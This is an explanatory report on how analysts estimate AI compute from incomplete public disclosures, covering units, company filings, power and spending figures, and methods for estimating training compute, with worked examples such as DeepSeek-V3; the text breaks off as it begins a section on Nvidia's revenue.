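# Estimating AI compute trends from incomplete public disclosures

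## What AI compute is, and who reports it

AI compute is the computation that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Analysts count it in arithmetic operations. The term also covers the stock of chips that could do this computation. Researchers track compute to learn how much of AI's progress comes from scale. Investors track it because the chips are expensive, and policymakers use it as a rough proxy for what a model can do and how risky it might be.

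Developers, chip makers and cloud companies publish few direct figures on AI compute, and usually for purposes other than measurement. Many of the public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organization that maintains open databases of AI models, chips and data centers. Epoch AI, like others who estimate compute, starts by establishing what a published number measures.

### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as 1,979 teraFLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, or about 2×10¹⁵ operations per second.

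Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. By convention, it covers the final training run and excludes failed runs and experiments. *Please Report Your Compute*, a 2023 opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, put the 1958 Perceptron at 7×10⁵ FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-4 at up to 3×10²⁵. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4 at about 5×10²⁶.

Inference compute is the compute used to run a trained model, whether for customers, for software agents or within the company that made it. Inference accounted for roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, according to the reported figures behind Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

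Computing capacity is how much computation a stock of chips could do at full speed. Analysts usually express it in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates this by dividing each chip's rated 8-bit speed by that of the H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 times the H100's speed, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025.

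The unit measures theoretical arithmetic performance and ignores memory and the links between chips, both of which matter a good deal for inference. Epoch AI has built an alternative index that includes them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, on this index, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. The choice of unit can therefore change the estimated growth rate of compute as well as the estimated amount.

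Utilization is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that a real workload achieves. At an assumed 40% utilization, an H100 performs about 790 teraFLOP/s, or 6.8×10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, compared with 1.7×10²⁰ at its rated speed. Interpreting the percentage requires knowing the number format. Chips usually run 16-bit arithmetic at about half their 8-bit speed, so 40% of the 16-bit rating is about 20% of the 8-bit rating.

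### Four quantities under one name

A headline about a company's "compute" may refer to chips sold, chips installed, chips available to a developer, or operations performed. These quantities can differ by from a few percent to a factor of hundreds.

At the start of 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the major vendors had sold or delivered AI chips totaling more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The total is meant to include chips that are ready for installation, so some were not yet running, and it does not exclude chips that owners have since retired.

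Because installation takes time, Epoch AI assumes that chips go live between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia books the sale. Epoch AI also finds that each quarter's additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the whole stock grows at that pace, between 63% and 89% of the chips vendors have sold are installed. Direct evidence on installed chips comes from individual sites and is partial. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute.

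The company that uses a chip may not be the one that owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. Google owns an enormous fleet, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gets only part of it, and Anthropic rents another part. An analyst who credits all of Google's chips to DeepMind and then adds Anthropic's rentals counts some chips twice. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and it is debatable whether the capacity it uses for this counts as OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI thinks that capacity may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet.

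The number of operations a fleet performs is its capacity multiplied by time and utilization. A fleet of 1.74 million H100e running at full rated speed for a year would perform about 1.1×10²⁹ FLOP. A training run the size of Grok 4's needs less than 0.5% of that, so treating a company's capacity as the training compute of its newest model would, in this case, overestimate it about 200-fold.

### The channels of disclosure

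Developers often omit training compute, measured in FLOP, from model papers and from the shorter model cards they publish with a release, where one would expect to find it. *Please Report Your Compute* found no unambiguous figure in any of the papers that won awards or honorable mentions at three major AI conferences in 2021. Developers also decide what to disclose with each release. Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The Israeli company AI21 Labs reported 6.00×10²³ FLOP in 2024 but had stopped giving a figure by 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI companies each year on how much they reveal.

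Company accounts are more regular, but they are in dollars. According to Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's revenue from compute products rose from $11.3 billion in its fiscal year 2023 to $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January, and the company doesn't consistently divide sales by chip model, though its executives add a good deal of detail on earnings calls. Reported sales can also lag shipments. Nvidia had started shipping its Rubin chips by the autumn of 2026 but had recognized no Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July. Some disclosures are vague. In an annual report, Nvidia wrote that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed "a meaningful amount" of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. That company is almost certainly OpenAI, which describes itself in those words, but "meaningful" could be more or less than the 10% of revenue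 that companies often use as a threshold for naming major customers.

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the prospectus a company files to list its shares in the United States. For the first half of 2026, it reported $8.95 billion of compute and infrastructure expenses, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, and $2.38 billion as the cost of serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* notes that the company gives no figure in gigawatts and no breakdown by the four families of chips it uses.

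Anthropic also redacted the total it has committed to spend on future capacity, and the figures that outsiders have published are hard to reconcile. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives its figure in the title, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives roughly $800 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* compares two more. MarketWatch's $807 billion mixes firm commitments with potential spending. Reuters's $518 billion is a minimum over a decade and comes from an earlier, confidential prospectus. Each figure may be correct for what it covers, but none measures the chips Anthropic has today.

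Power is the closest thing to a direct statement of capacity. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its fleet's power over time: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI appears to have rounded these figures to the nearest 0.1 GW, which matters most when the fleet is small. The 2023 fleet could have been between 0.15 and 0.25 GW, so the apparent tripling in 2024 is compatible with growth of 2.2 to 4.3 times. For 2025, the same rounding allows growth of 2.8 to 3.5 times.

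OpenAI did not say whether its power figure covered only the computing equipment or the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch AI thinks equipment alone is much more likely, but allows for the possibility that the figure was facility power, which would be 1.1 to 1.7 times the equipment's power. A company seeking capital for data centers also has some reason to choose the definition that makes its fleet look larger.

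Token counts would help outsiders estimate the compute used for inference, about which the other channels provide little information. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads or writes. A monthly total would give some measure of the work that a company's chips do for users, but a large model performs more operations per token than a small one, and a total can combine tokens from both. Wan and colleagues found that none of the companies they examined gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, published the compute and time that their models need for a specified task.

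Trade records show where hardware goes, but their product codes cover processors, memory and computers of every kind and cannot isolate AI chips, as World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* explains. The dollar values reflect price as well as quantity. Epoch AI has combined customs records with data on domestic production and estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Smuggling makes trade records less reliable because smugglers have good reason to misdescribe their cargo. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) mentions reports that Chinese companies acquire export-controlled chips illicitly.

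The remaining source is leaks. In a leaked memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of what OpenAI claimed for itself. OpenAI should not count as a neutral source here, because it was telling its investors how far behind a rival was. Epoch AI used the figure because it had no better one, and gave it a 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. Journalists have also obtained spending totals, such as $2.5 billion for Anthropic's cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI allows an error of about 20% either way on these totals, because the reporting may be inaccurate and outsiders don't know exactly which costs are included.

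### How thin the record is

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic check on what companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators about its flagship model. The average score rose from 37 in the first edition, in 2023, to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

Part of that fall reflects changes to the index rather than growing secrecy. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged, and the compilers deliberately made several stricter. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were included for the first time, and all four scored in the bottom half. In 2024, fourteen companies filled in reports for the index, often with facts they had never published before. In 2025, seven did, and the compilers searched public documents for the other six.

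The 2025 findings on compute do not depend on that comparison. Nine indicators cover compute: the amount used in the final training run, the amount including research and development, training time, hardware, the compute provider, energy use, carbon emissions, water use, and how the company divides compute among its teams. The 13 companies satisfied an average of 26% of these indicators. IBM and Writer satisfied all nine, and without them the average is 12%. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Midjourney satisfied none. Nine companies named their compute provider, the easiest of these facts to disclose, but only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute their final training run used.

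Neither makes very large models. IBM said its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. Wan and colleagues observe that the models that probably used the most compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, come from the developers that disclose the least. This is a problem for anyone fitting a trend to the published figures, because the missing values are not a random sample.

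Freely downloadable models also often lack public information about the chips used to train them. Ríos and colleagues examined roughly the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, as of May 2026. Their software searched each model's card, linked paper and code repository for signs of the chips used in training. It found none for at least 40% of the models, and found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of 3,876.

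Even that may slightly overstate how much developers disclose. The software accepted a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, as strong evidence, but a repository can mention CUDA because users will run the model on Nvidia chips. Estimating compute also requires the number of chips and how long they ran, not just the brand. Epoch AI's database of notable models lists training hardware for 38% of closed models, whose developers don't release the trained parameters. Some of those entries did not come from the developers, so the share that report it themselves must be lower.

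### The case for voluntary reporting

Researchers have been asking for better records since at least 2022. *Tracking compute stocks and flows*, a post of October that year, had regulation in mind: owners of numbered chips would declare them to an authority, much as holders of fissile material do. *Please Report Your Compute* appealed to custom instead. It asked researchers to state the FLOP of the final training run, along with the number format, and held that training time and hardware were no acceptable substitute. (With only those two, a reader has to guess the utilization.)

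The claimed benefits of reporting compute are mostly scientific. Other teams would know what a replication requires, and readers could distinguish gains due to scale from gains due to better algorithms. If compute predicts performance reasonably well, a public record of it would also give some warning of new capabilities.

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, argued that many large companies already log their compute by project, using tools that cloud providers sell, but lack a shared standard like those in financial accounting. Totals from different companies, or even different divisions, therefore can't be compared. Most of the data exist, but outsiders either cannot see them or could not compare them if they did. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) adds that loose definitions encourage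 gaming once a law ties requirements to a compute threshold, and proposes seven principles for tighter ones.

There are two reasons to doubt that custom will get companies to report their compute. The first is that compute is hard to measure. *Please Report Your Compute* found that software for counting operations sometimes counted too many or too few. That problem seems fixable. Incentives look like a worse problem, because companies may regard their compute as a competitive advantage, as Wan and colleagues suggest. The history of their index fits this. When its compilers asked companies directly in 2024, several gave FLOP figures for the first time. A year later fewer companies answered, and two gave a figure. The main alternative to custom is a legal duty to report.

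### What analysts ask of the figures

Some questions need only the right order of magnitude. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e, which is narrow enough to show that the company had closer to two million than 200,000. Planners who want to know roughly how much electricity or money the next generation of data centers will take often need only this level of precision.

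Google DeepMind's median for the same date is 1.58 million H100e, below OpenAI's 1.74 million, but its interval runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it is uncertain which company had more. The gaps between countries are large enough to be clear even with poor data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found about 75% of the performance in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch AI later used a different method, based on customs records, and got similar shares of 72% and 10%.

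Growth can be easier to estimate than size, because an error that affects every year by the same proportion cancels out. Suppose that OpenAI's gigawatts did refer to whole facilities. Its computing equipment would then have drawn less power each year than analysts assume, but the roughly threefold growth from 0.6 to 1.9 GW would still be correct as long as cooling and other overheads took a constant share. A change in definition between two dates would distort the growth estimate. If OpenAI had started including the capacity Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models in 2025, that year's figure and the growth multiple calculated from it could both be up to a quarter too high.

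## Estimating the training compute of one model

When a developer does not publish a model's training compute, an analyst has three ways to estimate it: count the operations that the model's design and data require, work out how much computation the chips did while they ran, or infer the compute from the model's test scores. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) credits the first two methods to a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, who were then at OpenAI.

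Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because an estimate from hardware usually requires a guess about utilization. It estimates compute from test scores when details of the model, its data and its hardware are all scarce.

### Counting operations

A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum. Many works, including *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), therefore count one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, per parameter per token.

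That covers the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters to make the prediction better. For each matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass does two. One finds how the error depends on a layer's inputs, so that the calculation can continue to the layer before it. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters. Each costs about as much as the original multiplication, so the backward pass takes about 4 FLOP per parameter per token and the total is 6:

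training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The last term is the number of tokens the model processes, counting repeats, so training twice on the same trillion tokens uses two trillion. Some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Epoch AI counts them as two, as chip makers do in their speed ratings. An analyst who overlooks the difference will be off by a factor of two.

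Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Only the parameters used for a given token, called active parameters, count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token. Using the larger number would make the estimate 18 times too high. If a closed developer discloses neither number, this method is not much use.

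The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the same sequence. These comparisons take operations but involve no parameters of their own. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) gives a version that includes them:

C = 6T [L(4d² + 2Sd + 3dh) + dV]

Here T is the number of training tokens, L the number of layers, d the model's width, h the width of its feed-forward layers, V the size of its vocabulary and S the sequence length. The 2Sd term is for the attention comparisons. In a model with a width of 8,192 and h about 2.7 times d, which is a common ratio, these comparisons add about 8% to each layer's operations at a sequence length of 4,096 tokens and about 270% at 131,072 tokens. Developers usually do most of their pretraining on short sequences and lengthen them near the end, so leaving out the comparisons causes a fairly small error.

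The shortcut can overestimate training compute for small models because it counts the parameters in the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and looking up a row in that table takes almost no arithmetic. For the original Transformer of 2017, Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count comes to 7.0×10¹⁸ FLOP. The shortcut gives 9.6×10¹⁸, or 38% more, because about 62 million of the model's 213 million parameters are in such tables. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which also checked the shortcut against a fuller count, notes that these tables contribute little in large models.

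*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives DeepSeek's own compute counts for four large models, at a sequence length of 4,096 tokens. It puts DeepSeek-V3 at about 250 billion FLOP per training token. The shortcut gives 6 × 37 billion, or 222 billion, which is 11% too low. The shortcut is also 19% too low for DeepSeek-V2, which has 21 billion active parameters, and 1% too low for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but it is about 10% too high for Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Errors of this size hardly matter when placing a model on a chart that spans many orders of magnitude.

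### Working from chips and time

The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute = number of chips × time × rated speed × utilization

Epoch AI, for example, estimates the training compute of Image GPT from OpenAI's statement that the model took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, or 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip. The V100 is rated at 125 teraFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At an assumed utilization of 30%, the total is 2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25×10¹⁴ × 0.3, or about 8.1×10²¹ FLOP.

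Two of those inputs are assumptions. OpenAI did not state the number format, so Epoch AI assumed that a major company in 2020 would have used 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI also had to choose the utilization. Large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of the rated speed, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. If 30% and 50% are the realistic limits, a guess of 40% is at most a third too high or a fifth too low.

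The usual range does not suit every chip. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a range of 15% to 35% for pretraining at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. It bases its calculations on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export controls. The H800 has the same rated speed for AI arithmetic as the H100 but slower links to other chips.

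Getting the number format wrong can distort an estimate more than getting utilization wrong. Before 2019 most developers trained with 32-bit numbers, then 16-bit became standard, and some have since moved much of the work to 8-bit. Each change let the same chip calculate faster. Epoch AI now uses a language model to help classify the formats in its database, and measured an error rate of 4% on 192 models. Confusing 8-bit with 16-bit training would double or halve an estimate based on hardware, but would not affect one based on counting operations.

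Chip-hours are sometimes estimated too. Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, based on what was known about Grok 3 and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. Epoch AI describes xAI's statements as often vague. If training took 5×10²⁶ FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, utilization was 57% at the 16-bit speed or about 28% at the 8-bit speed. The 16-bit figure would be unusually high for a large run, so at least one input may be wrong, or some of the work may have used 8-bit arithmetic.

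### DeepSeek-V3 worked both ways

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test of both methods because DeepSeek published the inputs to each. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.664 million H800-hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips. The operation count is:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP

The H800 is rated at about 989 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, 2.664 million chip-hours would have produced 9.5×10²⁴ FLOP, so the operation count implies a utilization of about 35%. At the 8-bit speed, which is twice as high, the total would have been 1.9×10²⁵ FLOP, and the implied utilization is about 17%.

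The true ceiling on throughput for this run was somewhere between the 8-bit and 16-bit ratings, because DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic but kept attention, the output layer and several other parts in higher precision. DeepSeek measures its own utilization against the 16-bit rating.

Suppose that an analyst had only the chip-hours and assumed 40% utilization. The error depends mainly on which rated speed the analyst picked:

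| Method | Estimate (FLOP) | Relative to the basic count |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.3×10²⁴ | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek's 250 billion FLOP per token × tokens | 3.7×10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Chip-hours, 16-bit speed, 40% utilization | 3.8×10²⁴ | 1.2 |
| Chip-hours, 8-bit speed, 40% utilization | 7.6×10²⁴ | 2.3 |

The 40% utilization rule of thumb comes from 16-bit training. Training in 8-bit, as DeepSeek did, doubles a chip's rated speed but not the speed a run achieves, because memory and communication don't speed up to match. An analyst who uses the 8-bit rating should therefore assume a lower utilization. For DeepSeek, combining the 8-bit rating with 40% utilization would have given a worse estimate than using the 16-bit rating.

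DeepSeek's measurements allow a further check. Zhao and colleagues report a utilization of 38.9% or 43.7% of the 16-bit rating, depending on how attention is counted. The lower figure excludes half of the comparisons between tokens, which are unnecessary because a token can only draw on the tokens before it. Multiplying 38.9% by the 9.5×10²⁴ FLOP that the chips could have done gives 3.7×10²⁴, the same as DeepSeek's operation count. The higher figure gives 4.1×10²⁴. Zhao and colleagues also report a speed of about 273 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours.

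These figures all come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows that the company's account is consistent but does not independently confirm it. It would still be hard to understate the chip-hours by a large factor without also changing the figures for speed, model size or number of tokens.

Rated speeds sometimes need checking too. Denain and Wu use 1,513 teraFLOP/s as the H800's 8-bit speed, about three-quarters of the figure used here. Their figure appears to be for a slower version that plugs into an ordinary server slot, but DeepSeek used the faster version. With the lower rating, DeepSeek-V3's implied 8-bit utilization would be 23%.

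All of these estimates cover pretraining only. DeepSeek used another 119,000 chip-hours to extend the length of text the model could handle and 5,000 for post-training, which together add less than 5% to the pretraining compute. DeepSeek's total of 2.788 million chip-hours excludes earlier research and trial runs, as does the usual definition of training compute.

### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

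Many closed developers disclose neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it, but anyone with access to the model can test it. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. An analyst can measure this relationship in models whose training compute is known, then use it to estimate another model's compute from its benchmark scores.

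Epoch AI collects the scores of many models with known training compute and fits a curve for each benchmark. It uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts flat when models can hardly answer any questions, rises through the middle and flattens again as they approach a perfect score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also notes a roughly sigmoidal relationship between scores and compute. In a simple form, with s as the score and C as the compute:

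s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log₁₀C − m)))

Here m sets the compute at which a model scores 50%, and a sets how steeply the curve rises. For a model with unknown compute, the analyst solves for C:

log₁₀C = m + (1/a) × ln(s / (1 − s))

Epoch AI repeats this across benchmarks and checks whether the results change much when it leaves out some of the scores. It then combines the results with other information about the developer's resources, such as cluster size.

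Because the curve flattens at both ends, very high and very low scores give imprecise estimates of compute. If a is 1, a score of 55% implies 1.6 times as much compute as a score of 50%, but a score of 95% implies 5.6 times as much as a score of 90%. Near the top, a few mislabeled questions could therefore change the estimate several-fold. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain found that most models below 10²⁴ FLOP did little or no better than random guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a model that scores 5 points higher than its compute would predict will appear to have used 2.6 times as much compute as it did.

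Better training methods cause a larger and more systematic error. If a developer finds a way to get the same score from less compute, a curve fitted to older models will overestimate the compute used to train the new model. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting the curve only to models of similar efficiency. For leading language models from 2024, it used models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

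Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made it much harder to infer training compute from benchmark scores. OpenAI introduced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. It scored far higher than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on science and mathematics questions, but Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the gain to a new training technique rather than a large increase in training compute. Another Epoch AI analysis, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), estimates that such techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute, a rough figure that varies by benchmark. If that figure is right, an analyst who placed a reasoning model on a curve for older models would overestimate its compute about tenfold.

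A reasoning model's score also depends on how long the model works on each question. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* analyzed OpenAI's published results and found that multiplying inference compute by 100 typically raised performance as much as multiplying reinforcement learning compute by 10,000. The same model can therefore score quite differently at two inference settings, which would lead an analyst to two different estimates of its training compute. I expect few benchmark-based estimates for reasoning models to be useful unless the comparison models were tested at similar settings.

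The method also creates a circularity when researchers later use the estimates to study benchmark performance. Suppose a researcher wants to know how well compute predicts scores on a benchmark and has 40 models, 20 of which have compute figures read off the fitted curve for that benchmark. Those 20 will lie exactly on the curve. Including them halves the average squared error and makes compute look like a better predictor, though they contain no new evidence about it. If the estimates came from several benchmarks, the points would lie near the curve instead of on it, but the problem would remain.

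For a similar reason, benchmark-derived estimates can't show whether training efficiency has improved. The method assumes that a new model turns compute into performance about as well as the models on the curve. Epoch AI records how it obtained each figure and advises researchers to exclude benchmark-derived estimates from studies of benchmarks and compute. The drawback is that the remaining models come mostly from more open developers.

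### Epoch AI's confidence grades

Epoch AI attaches one of three grades to the entries in its model database. Each stands for a 90% interval, meaning that Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value lies within it:

| Grade | Error either way | Interval for an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 3×10²⁴ to 3×10²⁵ |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ |
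| Speculative | Factor of about 31 | 3×10²³ to 3×10²⁶ |

An entry is "confident" if the developer reported the values directly or if Epoch AI could calculate them without assumptions. It can also be "confident" when the only unknown is the utilization of a large language-model run, because the plausible values are close together. Even the worst chip-hour estimate for DeepSeek-V3, 2.3 times the basic count, would fall within the interval.

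When more details are missing, an estimate is rated "likely". MedBERT's developers said they trained the medical language model for a week on one V100. They did not give the number format or say whether they used the chip's specialized matrix hardware, and Epoch AI thinks these details could change the estimate by a factor of four.

In a "speculative" estimate, the main inputs are guesses from a plausible range. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example. OpenAI disclosed neither the hardware nor the training time, so Epoch AI estimated both from secondhand reports. The grade reflects the chance that those reports are wrong, which a calculation from the reported figures alone would leave out.

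The grades are coarse. Errors of a factor of four and a factor of nine both count as "likely", and a single grade covers training compute, parameters and dataset size, reflecting whichever is least certain. A model with well-documented compute can therefore get a poor grade because its dataset size is uncertain. Epoch AI only began defining the grades as 90% intervals in June 2024, so a grade in an older copy of the database may mean something different. Combining the intervals of several models requires assumptions about how their errors are related.

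### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Epoch AI says that until recently most developers of large language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Leaving post-training out of an estimate therefore lowered it by only about 1%.

Reasoning models changed this because developers train them with a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training adjusts its parameters to make good solutions more likely. If post-training uses a tenth as much compute as pretraining, an estimate that omits it misses 9% of the total. If the two use equal amounts, it misses half. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* projected that reasoning training might reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year if it kept growing tenfold every few months.

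Reinforcement learning takes about 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, instead of the usual 6, if the developer trains once on everything the model writes. Generating each token of an attempted solution takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes the other 6. An early outside estimate put the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, at about 6×10²³ FLOP, based on 37 billion active parameters and about 2 trillion tokens. That would add nearly a fifth to the compute of DeepSeek-V3, though the number of tokens was very uncertain.

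Sometimes the developer describes the procedure well enough for an analyst to estimate the number of tokens. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning for 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts at each problem. Epoch AI assumed an average of 10,000 tokens per attempt, based on a graph in Microsoft's report, which gives a total of about 460 million tokens. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the factor of 6 gives 4×10¹⁹ FLOP, and including the generation of the attempts raises it to 5×10¹⁹. Both figures are less than 0.01% of the pretraining compute, so even a large error in the assumed length would barely change the estimate of the model's total training compute.

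For Llama-Nemotron Ultra, Nvidia disclosed 140,000 H100-hours of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI assumed the chip's 16-bit speed and 30% utilization, which gives 1.5×10²³ FLOP. Both assumptions are debatable. Nvidia used 8-bit arithmetic to generate text and 16-bit to update the parameters. Utilization during reinforcement learning is probably well below 30%, because the model generates text one token at a time and the chip spends much of that time fetching data from memory instead of calculating.

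By March 2026, Denain and Wu were treating utilization during reinforcement learning as a separate assumption. Their article puts it at 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. For Llama-Nemotron Ultra, the first range would imply 2.5×10²² to 1.0×10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning, and the second 5×10²¹ to 5×10²² FLOP. The choice of utilization alone could therefore change the estimate by a factor of 20. Nvidia had built the model on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 4×10²⁵ FLOP, so reinforcement learning was less than 1% of the total at any of these utilizations. The same uncertainty would matter much more for a model that used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

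Leading developers have mostly disclosed ratios. OpenAI showed a chart in which o3 had ten times the training compute of o1. Epoch AI thinks the chart almost certainly referred to reinforcement learning, partly because it included an early version of o1 that had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but still solved about a quarter of the problems on a difficult mathematics competition. A model with so little total compute could hardly have done that. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reported that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Without the starting amount, we can't tell much from this ratio about how much compute Grok 4's reinforcement learning used. It would be only 10% of the compute used to pretrain Grok 3 if Grok 3's reinforcement learning used 1% as much as its pretraining, but it would equal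 Grok 3's pretraining compute if that share was 10%.

### Reused models and synthetic data

Llama-Nemotron Ultra also shows why an analyst has to decide whose compute to count. Meta's pretraining contributed to the model's performance, but Nvidia did not pay for it. Epoch AI includes a reused base model in a model's training compute and records later fine-tuning in a separate column. This method suits a study of the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, but not a study of how much computing Nvidia did.

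Adding up compute figures that include the base model counts that model more than once. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, and DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.9×10²⁴ including V3, its base. The sum is about 7.2×10²⁴, but training both models took only about 3.9×10²⁴. When Denain and Wu total a company's training runs, they count each base model once.

Synthetic data, which is text generated by another model, raises a harder version of the same problem. Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra partly on text from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on text from OpenAI's o3-mini. Suppose a developer trains a 14-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens generated by DeepSeek-V3. The training run takes 8.4×10²² FLOP. Generating the text takes another 7.4×10²², which nearly doubles the total. If the total also includes the training of DeepSeek-V3, it rises to 3.4×10²⁴, about 40 times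 the compute of the training run alone.

Epoch AI leaves open whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger model that generated its training data. Counting all of that compute seems excessive when many other models and customers also use the larger model, but counting none of it makes the small model look remarkably efficient. Lawmakers who set compute thresholds have to choose a rule, but for an analyst comparing models, it's probably best to report the compute for the final run and for generating the data separately, since the small model's developer may have done only one of them.

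## Estimating chip stocks from revenue, power and spending

A single training run uses only some of a developer's chips, and only for a time. Analysts estimate how many chips exist, or how many one company can use, from figures for money and electricity, because companies disclose these more often than chip counts. They divide revenue or spending by a price per chip, or power by the watts each chip needs, and most of the uncertainty comes from these divisors.

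### Nvidia: from revenue to chips

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips and reports its sales every quarter, so estimates usually start with its accounts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales analyzes them quarter by quarter. A simplified calculation for Nvidia's fiscal year 2025 (February 2024 to January 2025) shows the steps.

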